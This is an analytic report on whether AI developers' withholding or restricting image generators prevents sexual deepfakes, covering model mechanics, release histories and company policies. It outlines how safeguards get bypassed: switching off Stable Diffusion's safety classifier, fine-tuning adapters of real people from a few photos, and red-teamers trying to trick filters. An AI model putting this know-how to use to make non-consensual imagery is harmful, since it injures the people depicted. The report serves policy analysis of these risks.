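# Whether Withholding AI Image Generators Protects People from Sexual Deepfakes

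## What developers hold back, and what it would mean for this to work

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Researchers and lawmakers class it as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also covers real intimate pictures made or shared without consent. People faked such pictures long before AI, but doing it well in Photoshop took time and practice. Free face-swapping programs made it easier from about 2017, and in 2022 new image generators could produce near-photographic images from a written description. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a surge in sexual deepfakes after that year, the vast majority of women and girls.

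A few developers have responded by keeping an image generator to themselves. Others let the public use theirs only on company servers, and others have removed sexual pictures from the training data or blocked sexual requests. In this report, withholding means any of these decisions to keep a generator, or one of its abilities, from the public. Whether withholding protects anyone depends a good deal on how the tools work and what people can do with their own copy of a generator.

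### From a sentence to a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise. To train one, a developer takes a very large collection of captioned pictures, adds random noise to them in varying amounts, and has a neural network guess the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind the Stable Diffusion generator, write the training objective as

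$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of the picture at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption $y$ turned into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and added noise.

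To generate a picture, the program works in reverse. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate which part is noise, subtracts some of that, and repeats the process, from 25 to 1,000 times in the models of 2021. The user's text guides the estimate at every step. A decoder then expands the compressed result into a full-size picture. This compression was the main advance of Rombach and colleagues. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on the pixels, and the best of them took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time to train. Working on a compressed version meant that both training and use needed far less computing power, which helps explain why people can now run such models at home.

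An image model generates pictures rather than looking up stored photographs, and what it can draw depends mostly on its training data. If that data includes many nudes and many pictures of a film star, the model can draw nudes and can draw the film star. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that a sexual deepfake needs both abilities at once. A developer can therefore try to remove either one.

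Some newer generators work differently. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a chatbot produces words. The model also accepts photographs, not just text, and this matters more for sexual deepfakes than how it builds the picture.

### Editing a photograph, and teaching a model a face

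A generator that works from text alone cannot draw a private person, because it was not trained on pictures of her. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a yellow alarm clock. However detailed the description, the models of the time drew a different yellow clock. There are two ways around this limit.

One is editing, in which the user supplies a photograph and the model changes it. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained a model on a large set of example edits they produced with a language model and Stable Diffusion. Their model takes a picture and a written instruction and returns the altered picture in seconds, with no training on the particular subject. A related technique, inpainting, regenerates one region of a picture and leaves the rest alone. By 2025 image editing had become an ordinary consumer feature, and OpenAI's *Addendum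 to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists taking in images and transforming them among the new model's main abilities. A nudification tool is an editor with a single purpose, turning a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The user only has to supply the photograph.

The other way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of images. The DreamBooth method needs three to five photographs of a subject. The user pairs them with a rare word and the name of the subject's general class, such as "dog". After about five minutes of training on one data-centre chip, a prompt containing the rare word produces that particular dog, in poses and places that appear in none of the photographs. The class word is important because it lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs to fill in what the photographs don't show. A second term in the training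 objective preserves the model's ability to generate other dogs.

Ruiz and colleagues tested this on 30 objects and pets, such as backpacks, stuffed animals and cats, but it also works on people. Kamachee and colleagues count it among the tools that made sexual deepfakes a problem for anyone with a few pictures online, when before they had mostly affected celebrities.

DreamBooth retrains the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to use with it. These are saved as an adapter, an add-on file that gives the base model one new ability, such as depicting one person. Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Researchers still use image sets of about that size. For *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts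 in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), a study of what adapters contain, researchers trained adapters of 19 public figures on 19 to 46 photographs each, all from ordinary web image searches. Once someone has trained an adapter, anyone who downloads the file can use it without doing the training themselves.

### Who can still check

Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps this file on its own servers, and users send requests and receive pictures. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

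With a hosted model, every request and every picture passes through the developer's systems. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first checks each request and can refuse it before the generator runs. A separate monitoring model then checks the text and any uploaded photographs for malicious edits, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Such checks make up a hosted model's moderation layer. The host can also limit how many requests a person makes, suspend accounts, and quickly change the rules for everyone. These controls reach many pictures, since OpenAI's hosted tools produce 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

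Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see users' requests, suspend their accounts or recall copies. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it attached a licence with usage terms and a classifier to block sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues judge that neither was a substantial barrier. Nobody could enforce the terms against people running the model in private, and the classifier was separate software that users could turn off. Changes the developer makes to the weights before release remain in the copies people download, but users can alter the weights again by retraining the model.

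A company that hosts its model can check how people use it, but it can also choose not to. Users of Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexual deepfakes on a large scale in late December 2025. Hosting also has drawbacks. Solaiman (2023) argues in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that closed systems limit outside research and concentrate power in a few rich companies.

### Forms of withholding, from strictest to mildest

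Solaiman sorts releases into six levels by who can access the model, from fully closed to fully open. The list here is a little longer because developers also withhold by limiting what a model can do.

1. No publication. Outsiders get nothing and may not know that the model exists.
2. A paper without code or weights. Google announced its Imagen generator in 2022 and kept the system inside the company, so only Google could study it. A detailed paper still helps others to build a copy.
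3. Staged release. The developer lets small groups in first and widens access as it learns about misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months. For a model that will end up open-weight, Kamachee and colleagues suggest hosted use first, then hosted fine-tuning, then part of the weights. The risk is a leak. Stability AI began with hosted access to Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.
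4. Hosting only. The public can use the model indefinitely and never gets the file.
5. Data filtering before release. The developer removes sexual images from the training data so that the model does not learn to make them, and may then publish the weights. Stability AI did so for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Further training can put the ability back, but somebody has to do that training.
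6. Blocking one use. The model stays available for everything else, and the moderation layer turns away sexual requests.
7. Withdrawal after release. With a hosted model this takes effect at once. With files that people have already downloaded it may do little. In May 2025 Civitai, a platform where users share models and adapters, banned those made to depict real people, and users organised to re-upload more than 5,000 of them elsewhere.

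The order reflects how much the public loses, which is only loosely related to how much protection anyone gains. A well-run block on a hosted model could easily stop more sexual deepfakes than a careless data filter on an open-weight one. Developers also combine forms of withholding. OpenAI, for example, hosts its generators, filters their training data and blocks sexual deepfakes.

### One refusal, three kinds of image

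A block on sexual content usually catches three things that differ a great deal in law and in harm.

Some of what developers hold back is lawful, namely sexual or nude pictures of invented adults. Industry and researchers label these NSFW ("not safe for work"), a term for sexual material in general. Whether a generator should make them depends on taste, culture and local law, and the pictures don't have a victim in the way a deepfake does.

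Whether a sexual image wrongs someone depends on who it shows and whether that person consented, and a classifier cannot determine either from the image alone. Solaiman warns that technical filters may fail to separate consensual from non-consensual content, or even sexual content from ordinary nudity.

Child sexual abuse imagery is far graver than sexual deepfakes of adults, but it is easier to write a rule for. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, observe that consent is never in question there, because US federal law bans any sexually explicit depiction of a minor. Developers can also have their training data checked against law enforcement databases of known images, while no comparable database exists for adults. Ding and Suresh criticize policy documents for grouping the two problems together and then proposing methods that mostly suit the child case. Developers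 do build separate tools for child abuse imagery. OpenAI (2026), for example, published documentation in November for a classifier that covers only those images. The categories still overlap, since a fake nude of a real 15-year-old is both a sexual deepfake and child abuse imagery.

A filter cannot detect whether someone consented to a sexual image, so the simple solution is to refuse everything sexual, which also blocks people making lawful erotic pictures. This approach also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In its Images 2.5 tests, OpenAI reports one result for sexual content and puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a leftover category along with religious satire, so a good score on the sexual category reveals little about deepfakes in particular. Kamachee and colleagues count NSFW material as a stand-in for non-consensual intimate imagery and acknowledge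 that this is an assumption. The assumption is reasonable where nothing better exists, but Hawkins and colleagues note that a model advertised for explicit pictures may depict only people who do not exist.

### Three tests of whether it works

People who say that withholding "works" can mean quite different things by it. Three questions keep the meanings apart:

1. The own-tool test: does the developer's own tool stop producing the images?
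2. The effort test: does making them become harder for ordinary users?
3. The total test: are fewer made in total?

Suppose a teenager asks a hosted generator for a fake nude of a classmate, and it refuses. He may drop the idea, spend the evening looking for another tool and give up, or open a nudification app and have the picture two minutes later. In all three cases the developer records one request and one refusal, which counts as a success under the own-tool test. The developer can't tell whether he got the picture elsewhere, which is what matters to the classmate.

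A blocked user can get the same result from another tool. Because of this substitution, passing the own-tool test does not imply passing the total test. Ding and Suresh describe an ecosystem of face-swapping models, dating back to 2017, and nearly 200 nudification programs built on them, all outside the control of the large AI companies. A perfect filter at OpenAI would not affect any of them. Marginal risk, a term used in debates over release, is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

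Making sexual deepfakes harder to produce reduces their number only if some people give up. Kamachee and colleagues think many would, partly because a large number of perpetrators are minors. But even if making an adapter became difficult, the number of deepfakes could stay high, because a few skilled people could still make adapters for everyone else, and each downloaded copy can produce an almost unlimited number of pictures. Conversely, a filter that misses one request in a hundred fails a strict reading of the own-tool test but may still turn away most casual users.

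The tests also differ in how easy they are to measure. Anybody with access to a generator can check what it refuses, and researchers can compare the time and skill that different tools demand. Nobody can count all sexual deepfakes, because a picture made and kept on a home computer leaves no public trace. Researchers instead rely on downloads, site visits and hotline reports, which can change even when the number of deepfakes doesn't. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures showing that reports involving generative AI to the main US hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Those reports include grooming guides as well as images, and a hotline also receives more reports when more people know about it.

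## What developers' own documents say about their release decisions

A developer that withholds an image generator usually explains the decision in writing. It may publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. It also publishes launch announcements and usage policies, and employees occasionally write essays. OpenAI also has a Model Spec, which describes at length how it wants its models to behave. Readers can learn from these documents who tested a generator, which risks worried the company, what it held back and what might have changed its decision. Sexual deepfakes get less attention in them than one might expect.

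### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, because it worried about misuse of the full model. It later used much the same procedure for images. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the waits between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a commentary from before the final stage, OpenAI planned to publish the complete model unless the smaller ones had bad consequences, and had so far found no malicious use of them.

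That finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI couldn't monitor how people used the copies they had downloaded. The delay was also becoming less useful as others reproduced the model. OpenAI knew of five groups that had already reproduced the complete model, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling did so in August 2019. When OpenAI released the largest version, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

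### Why Google kept Imagen

When Google Research announced its image generator, Imagen, in 2022, it reported that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's generator, DALL-E 2. It also explained how the system worked: a large language model encodes the description, a diffusion model turns it into a tiny picture, and two more models enlarge that picture to 1,024 pixels a side. But it released neither the code nor a public demo.

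It had several reasons:

- **Misuse.** Text-to-image models could affect society in complex ways, and Google thought the risk of misuse made it hard to publish code or a demo responsibly. It didn't name any particular misuse.
- **Uncurated data.** Google had filtered pornography and toxic language out of part of the training data. It had also used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that it knew to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.
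- **Bias.** Early checks found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.
- **Weak pictures of people.** Raters liked Imagen's pictures noticeably better when there was nobody in them.
- **A lack of tests.** Researchers had done little work on how to measure social bias in text-to-image models, and Google considered such measures essential to responsible release.

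Google mentions pornography twice in this explanation, both times as part of the training data. It never mentions fake sexual pictures of real people. It may have had them in mind under "misuse", but anyone who cites Imagen as a generator withheld to prevent sexual deepfakes is adding a reason that Google didn't give in its announcement. Google's fourth reason was that Imagen draws people badly, which also makes it a poor tool for deepfakes. Fixing that flaw would have removed one objection to release but increased the risk of misuse.

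Google based these reasons on its own testing, which it called small in scale. It wrote that it would not release Imagen to the public "without further safeguards in place", and it promised to work on a framework for weighing the value of outside auditing against the risks of open access. Neither statement includes a threshold that an outsider could check. Later in 2022, Google also withheld the model and code for its video generator, Imagen Video.

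### DALL-E 2 and its waiting list

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in stages, starting with a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. A month later, OpenAI's Joanne Jang reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) that those users had made more than 3 million images. The company said it would now admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and more once it had learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. It opened a beta version that July. Its content policy banned violent, adult and political images, and the company used prompt and upload filters and human monitoring to enforce the policy.

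Jang also reported that OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible for those violations. Jang did not say how many images users had downloaded or shared, but even if they had downloaded or shared all 3 million, OpenAI would have flagged fewer than about 1,500 and reviewers would have confirmed fewer than about 450 as violations.

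This low rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI had picked many of these users, and they knew the company could see what they did. The figure excludes requests the filters refused and violations nobody flagged. It also combines every kind of forbidden image, so it doesn't show how many were sexual or how many of those depicted real people.

OpenAI asked its early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. Jang attributed this request to biases the model had picked up from its training data, not to the risk of deepfakes. The request covered only sharing, so users could still make such pictures.

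### What the filter took out

Besides moderating requests, OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data, and it described the process in a post. Staff defined each category and collected a few hundred examples that fitted and a few hundred that didn't. They trained a classifier on these, then improved it by having people label the images it was likely to misclassify. They then ran the classifier over hundreds of millions of images.

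OpenAI set its training-data filter to catch nearly all prohibited images. The filter removed about 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI argued that over-filtering was the better choice because it could always teach a model something new later through fine-tuning, while making a model forget something is much harder. To check the result, it trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when somebody asked for it.

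Filtering out sexual images also skewed the model's output toward men, which OpenAI had not expected. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. Its best guess was that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might also be biased.

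The remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. Each picture $x$ received the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

where the probabilities come from a second classifier that guesses which of the two data sets a picture came from. If it gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, and the picture counts four times. This tends to boost the sort of picture that the filter had thinned out. After the correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. So data filtering has costs that have nothing to do with people who want sexual pictures, though a developer who looks for those costs can reduce at least some of them.

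OpenAI also recognized that its caution had limits. Its risk document for DALL-E 2, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, acknowledged that even a harmless preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and OpenAI's waiting lists and filters did not apply to it.

### From refusing whole subjects to preventing particular harms

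OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) reports that the company had outside experts attack the image generator before launch, a practice known as red teaming. OpenAI made a bigger change in 2025, when it began to loosen its rules.

OpenAI began with text, relaxing its Model Spec's rules on sexual and violent content in February 2025 in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism". Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that the new version allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. OpenAI's stated principle was that no idea is off limits for discussion, so long as the model does not cause significant harm.

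ChatGPT's built-in image generator followed in March. Jang, who by then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company was giving up blanket refusals in sensitive areas to focus on preventing real-world harm. She argued that staff at an AI company should not decide what other people may create. She also thought that developers undervalue small everyday pleasures, such as a good joke picture, when weighing them against imagined worst cases, and that they rarely consider what is lost when a request is refused, because nobody sees what people would have made.

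These are decent arguments against refusing to draw a heavier version of somebody, which is one of Jang's examples. They are weak when applied to sexual deepfakes, where the victim is real and an everyday benefit is hard to find. Jang doesn't discuss sexual images of real people in the essay, and she reports that OpenAI chose stronger protections wherever a decision affected under-18s.

OpenAI's new policy also allowed ChatGPT to draw public figures and set up a list for people who wanted to opt out. Making a sexual deepfake requires the ability to draw both a particular person and sexual content. The policy restored some of the first ability, so OpenAI's protection against deepfakes depended more heavily on blocking sexual content. The opt-out list works best for people who know it exists and whom the system can recognise, and film stars are more likely to meet those conditions than a user's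 classmates.

Jang credits "more precise technical levers" for making the change possible, and the case for the change depends largely on them. OpenAI can allow harmless edits of a woman's photograph without harming her if its moderation layer can tell them from degrading ones. If it often can't, a looser policy will let through some images that a blanket refusal would have stopped. Jang's essay contains no measurements of how well the moderation layer makes this distinction.

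### Sora 2 and consent in advance

Six months later OpenAI was much stricter with video. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published with the launch of the video generator on 30 September, lists the use of people's likenesses without consent among the main new risks. OpenAI began by inviting a limited number of users. It restricted uploads of pictures showing a photorealistic person and banned all video uploads. It also blocked users from generating public figures from text descriptions.

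For other real people, OpenAI reversed the default it had used for ChatGPT's images, where public figures had to object if they didn't want to be depicted. Sora 2 was supposed to depict someone only if that person had agreed through a feature called cameo, which also let them control how others used their likeness. The company added classifiers to stop non-consensual nudity in videos of people who had agreed to appear.

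OpenAI's staff tested for new dangers, and outside testers from its Red Team Network tried to produce forbidden material, including nudity, sexual content and misuse of people's likeness. They also uploaded forbidden pictures and tried to trick the safety systems. OpenAI used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. The outside testers could suggest improvements, but OpenAI does not say that they could delay the launch.

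The company then turned thousands of hostile prompts from this work into an automatic test and scored sexual content with a real person's likeness separately from other sexual content. This makes the card more useful on deepfakes than the later one for Images 2.5.

OpenAI called the launch iterative and warned that specific safeguards might change depending on what it learned from use. It did not commit to loosening the upload rules after any particular result, or to closing the app after any particular number of abusive videos.

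### Adult mode, and the end of the Sora app

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and, when critics objected, replied that "We are not the elected moral police of the world." OpenAI told Nolan that its limits on harmful uses such as deepfakes would stay despite this change.

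The decision also had a commercial side. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen strong demand for romantic and sexual chatbots. She thought it might be trying to keep its users while attracting some from specialist services such as Replika. xAI already offered sexualised companions.

OpenAI planned to release the feature in December 2025, then in early 2026. It narrowed the plan to text, excluding sexual images, and in March 2026 shelved it without setting a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, lists several reasons.

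Some of the reported reasons were about safety. Engineers who trained models on sexual material found that the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments. The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests, a serious problem for a feature meant to exclude children. Some staff could not see what erotica had to do with the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI should risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and in The Next Web's view, this may have been the deciding factor. None of the reported reasons involved sexual deepfakes.

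The engineers' trouble also complicates OpenAI's 2022 argument for over-filtering DALL-E 2's data, which was that it could add an ability later. When the company tried to add one to models it had built to avoid sexual content, the work was harder than it expected. The cases differ, because these were text models and OpenAI wanted to exclude illegal material. The work is easier for someone who doesn't care what else a model produces.

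In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app. The Next Web reports commercial reasons for the closure. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, and investors preferred that the company combine ChatGPT with its coding tools. After the announcement, a licensing deal with Disney collapsed, along with Disney's planned $1 billion investment.

Closing Sora took a video generator away from everyone, including people who might have abused it. The reason for the closure hardly matters to a possible victim, but it matters for predicting what a company will do next. A generator withdrawn because of abuse will probably stay closed until its safeguards improve, while one that cost too much to run may return as soon as computing gets cheaper. Counting Sora's closure as restraint would also make developers look more cautious than they were.

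### Meta's Instagram feature

Meta reversed itself faster. In July 2026 it introduced Muse Image, which let anyone tag a public Instagram account in a conversation with Meta's AI and get new images based on that account's posts. Torres (2026) reports in *Meta Kills Instagram AI Deepfake Feature After Backlash* that Meta had included every public account by default. People received no notice when somebody used their pictures and could not opt out beforehand. Within days Meta switched the feature off and acknowledged what Torres, citing The Verge, calls "significant backlash".

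The objection was to fabricating any picture of a person without their consent, sexual or not. Meta already had rules against non-consensual intimate imagery, and Torres reports a worry that the tool opened the way to abuse but no sexual images made with it. The case is therefore a clear example of a company giving in to criticism, but poor evidence of how many sexual deepfakes a withdrawal prevents. It does show how much defaults matter. OpenAI had launched Sora 2 with opt-in consent for likenesses less than a year earlier, so the safer design was already public when Meta chose one without opt-in consent.

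Meta did not indicate whether Muse Image would come back with different consent rules.

### Where sexual deepfakes come in the rulebooks

A company's standing rules are a better guide to how seriously it takes a risk than its individual launch decisions, which change more often. OpenAI has three relevant sets of rules.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the model from producing erotica, extreme gore, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual acts. The rule covers text, audio and images, with exceptions for contexts such as science, news and art. In an accompanying comment, OpenAI says it is exploring ways to allow erotica for adults while keeping a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

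Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. The erotica rule is at the "system" level, so OpenAI can change it for a particular product or age group, but users and outside developers can't. "Root" rules are one level higher, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The Spec also opens with a short list of uses that OpenAI will never permit, including child sexual abuse material, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. Sexual deepfakes of adults are not listed by name, although a general commitment to privacy could cover them.

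In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including harm minimization, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the red lines unchanged and judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. None of the 16 headings in his discussion of the changes is about sexual content, so the position on sexual images probably survived the revision, though his comparison does not prove that the wording is the same. He also noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on privacy and breaches of law when it explains what root rules are for, which could matter for sexual deepfakes wherever they are illegal.

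OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for risks of severe harm, covers biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes how OpenAI applied the framework to an image generator. Testers gave the model questions about biology and hacking, had it draw a picture containing its reasoning and answer, and graded the result. The model did not reach the "High" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI treated it as a high biological risk as a precaution and added a special monitor for dangerous biological content.

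The same card lists sexual deepfakes near the top of its new problems because the model's greater realism could make them more convincing, but they have no threshold. OpenAI responds that such images break its usage policies and that it has safeguards on prompts and images. The company enforces the usage policies, which are the third set of rules, mainly against individual customers. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers who break the rules may lose access.

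This division makes some sense, since the framework is for catastrophes and a sexual deepfake, however cruel, is not one. But it means that although OpenAI has decided in advance which biological capabilities make a model high risk, it has published no level of realism or misuse at which it would withhold an image generator because of sexual deepfakes.

The Spec contains a small piece of marginal-risk reasoning. OpenAI lets its models translate or reformat restricted material that a user supplies, because the user already has it and many other tools could do the same. OpenAI does not argue that, because nudification apps already exist, one more would add little risk. The exception forbids the model from adding new disallowed content, which rules out making a fake nude from a clothed photograph.

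### Stated reasons, motives and effects

Documents like these are good evidence of what a company was willing to say publicly on a certain date. Outsiders can see from them, for instance, that Google's stated reasons for withholding Imagen did not include sexual deepfakes. Critics can also use them to hold a company to its earlier statements when it changes course.

Motives are harder to establish from these documents. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that it aims to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm", as well as to prevent serious harm to users and others. A ban on sexual deepfakes serves both aims, and readers can't tell from the text which one counted for more. The case of adult mode suggests how much an official explanation can leave out. OpenAI said it wanted to do "long-term research" on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Investors' doubts became public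 only because anonymous sources, who have motives of their own, described them to the *Financial Times*.

A written rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the German site KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 Spec, and concludes that only use can show how closely they follow it.

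The documents offer the least evidence about the effects of these decisions. In 2022 Jang wrote that OpenAI believed its request about faces had been "effective in limiting potential harm". That may well be right, but OpenAI published no count of the faces users shared and had no comparison group of users without the rule.

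## Arguments over whether one developer's restraint can matter

Discover Magazine's *Text-To-Image AI* contrasts how three developers handled their image generators in 2022. Google kept its generator private, OpenAI let people in gradually, and Stability AI published everything. Only Stability AI's decision mattered much to someone who wanted to make a sexual deepfake. The basic argument against restraint by a single developer is that others will build the same thing and the least cautious of them will publish it, so the careful developer can only delay its release at most.

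### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI published its paper on DALL-E 2 on 13 April 2022. In the second week of August, Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August, a date also given in Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). The weights had leaked a few days earlier, so the application process for researchers no longer controlled who had the model.

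Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model's safety filter as a way to remove images the user might not want, and said users could readily adjust it. Such a filter can help users avoid seeing nudity by accident, but it doesn't protect a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake, because the person making the image controls the filter.

Later that year, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew blamed both companies in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, but they accepted that OpenAI's safeguards had held. They had read posts by people who tried and failed to get pornography out of DALL-E 2, often losing their accounts, and they knew of no clear success. That evidence is anecdotal, and other researchers later got some sexual images out of the model. But three years later, Kamachee and colleagues still knew of no case in which people had used DALL-E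 2 to make sexual deepfakes at scale.

Casper and his co-authors objected that OpenAI had made the next such generator a safer investment by showing that one was possible, and had published many details of its method. Neither Stability AI nor anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion had to accept OpenAI's terms of use. The researchers concluded that the least protected version of a technology determines how accessible that technology is. They wanted developers to show restraint earlier, by doing less work on risky abilities and disclosing less about it.

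OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper probably saved Stability AI some time in building Stable Diffusion, but nobody has shown how much. Casper and colleagues report that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal source of inspiration, and the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits insights from both DALL-E 2 and Imagen. But the core of Stable Diffusion was latent diffusion, a method of working on compressed pictures that Rombach and colleagues had published in December 2021, four months before OpenAI's paper. Rombach co-led the Stable Diffusion project, and Stability AI trained the model in about a month on its cluster of 4,000 data-centre chips. With that method, team and hardware, the company might well have built an open generator in 2022 without DALL-E 2.

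The point about funding has some support. Fortune (2024) reports that Stability AI quickly attracted two prominent investment firms by offering an open alternative to private models such as OpenAI's, so OpenAI's caution had become part of a competitor's sales pitch. The evidence is imperfect, because the first Stable Diffusion model had already been out for two months when one of the investors announced the deal in October 2022, so the money may have paid for later models instead.

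### How long other withheld generators stayed ahead

GPT-2 is the earliest well-documented case of copying. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), two Brown University students reproduced it to support their view that publishing only part of the work was futile, because a malicious group could do the same without much trouble. One of them also complained that OpenAI was holding its model back for several months, when people who find security flaws in software often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

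The table compares that case with three image and video generators. It shows the time from the first announcement of each withheld system to the release of an open substitute.

| Withheld system | Announced | Open model that followed | Gap | Grounds for calling it comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (text) | February 2019 | Brown students' copy, August 2019 | 6 months | Shevlane and Dafoe describe it as a replication |
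| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months | Opinion of Casper and colleagues, without a test |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 3 months | Weak: outsiders could not run Imagen to compare them |
| Imagen Video (video) | October 2022 | Stable Video Diffusion, November 2023 | 13 months | Weak: Kamachee and colleagues list the open model as popular but don't compare it with closed ones |

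These gaps are approximate. Stable Diffusion's images were 512 pixels on each side at launch, half the width of those from DALL-E 2 or Imagen, so it could be considered inferior and the date of a true equal put later. But it was better for making sexual deepfakes from the start because, unlike DALL-E 2, it didn't block such requests. Tools based on DreamBooth followed in September 2022 and extended the danger from celebrities to private people.

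A gap can also be longer than the delay that withholding caused. If OpenAI had published DALL-E 2's weights in April 2022, people could have downloaded a strong image generator about four months sooner, although one trained on data with most of the sexual pictures removed. OpenAI's decision therefore delayed open access by about four months at most, and by less if the company's paper sped up Stability AI's work.

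### The reply to "the cat is out of the bag"

Casper returned to the question in 2025 with Kamachee and other colleagues, this time about video. Several capable video generators were already available to download, so a developer could reasonably ask why it should make the next one safer. The researchers call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it.

Their main reply is that extra effort puts many people off, especially teenagers. They add that a safeguard can keep users who wanted nothing sexual from getting a nude by accident. It also makes intent easier to establish, because someone who has bypassed it can hardly claim not to have known what they were doing. Lawmakers can also write rules against bypassing it.

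They also argue that early releases matter more than later ones because other people build on them. LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train popular models that people still use. An unsafe release also attracts a community that writes guides and add-ons for it, which remain available. If this is right, the first developer to publish in a new field has more influence, good or bad, than the tenth.

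LAION-5B is better evidence that early choices matter than that one developer's restraint matters today. It shows that a bad early decision is hard to undo, which the pessimists also believe about Stable Diffusion. A later developer can't reverse the first unsafe release, though it can avoid adding another.

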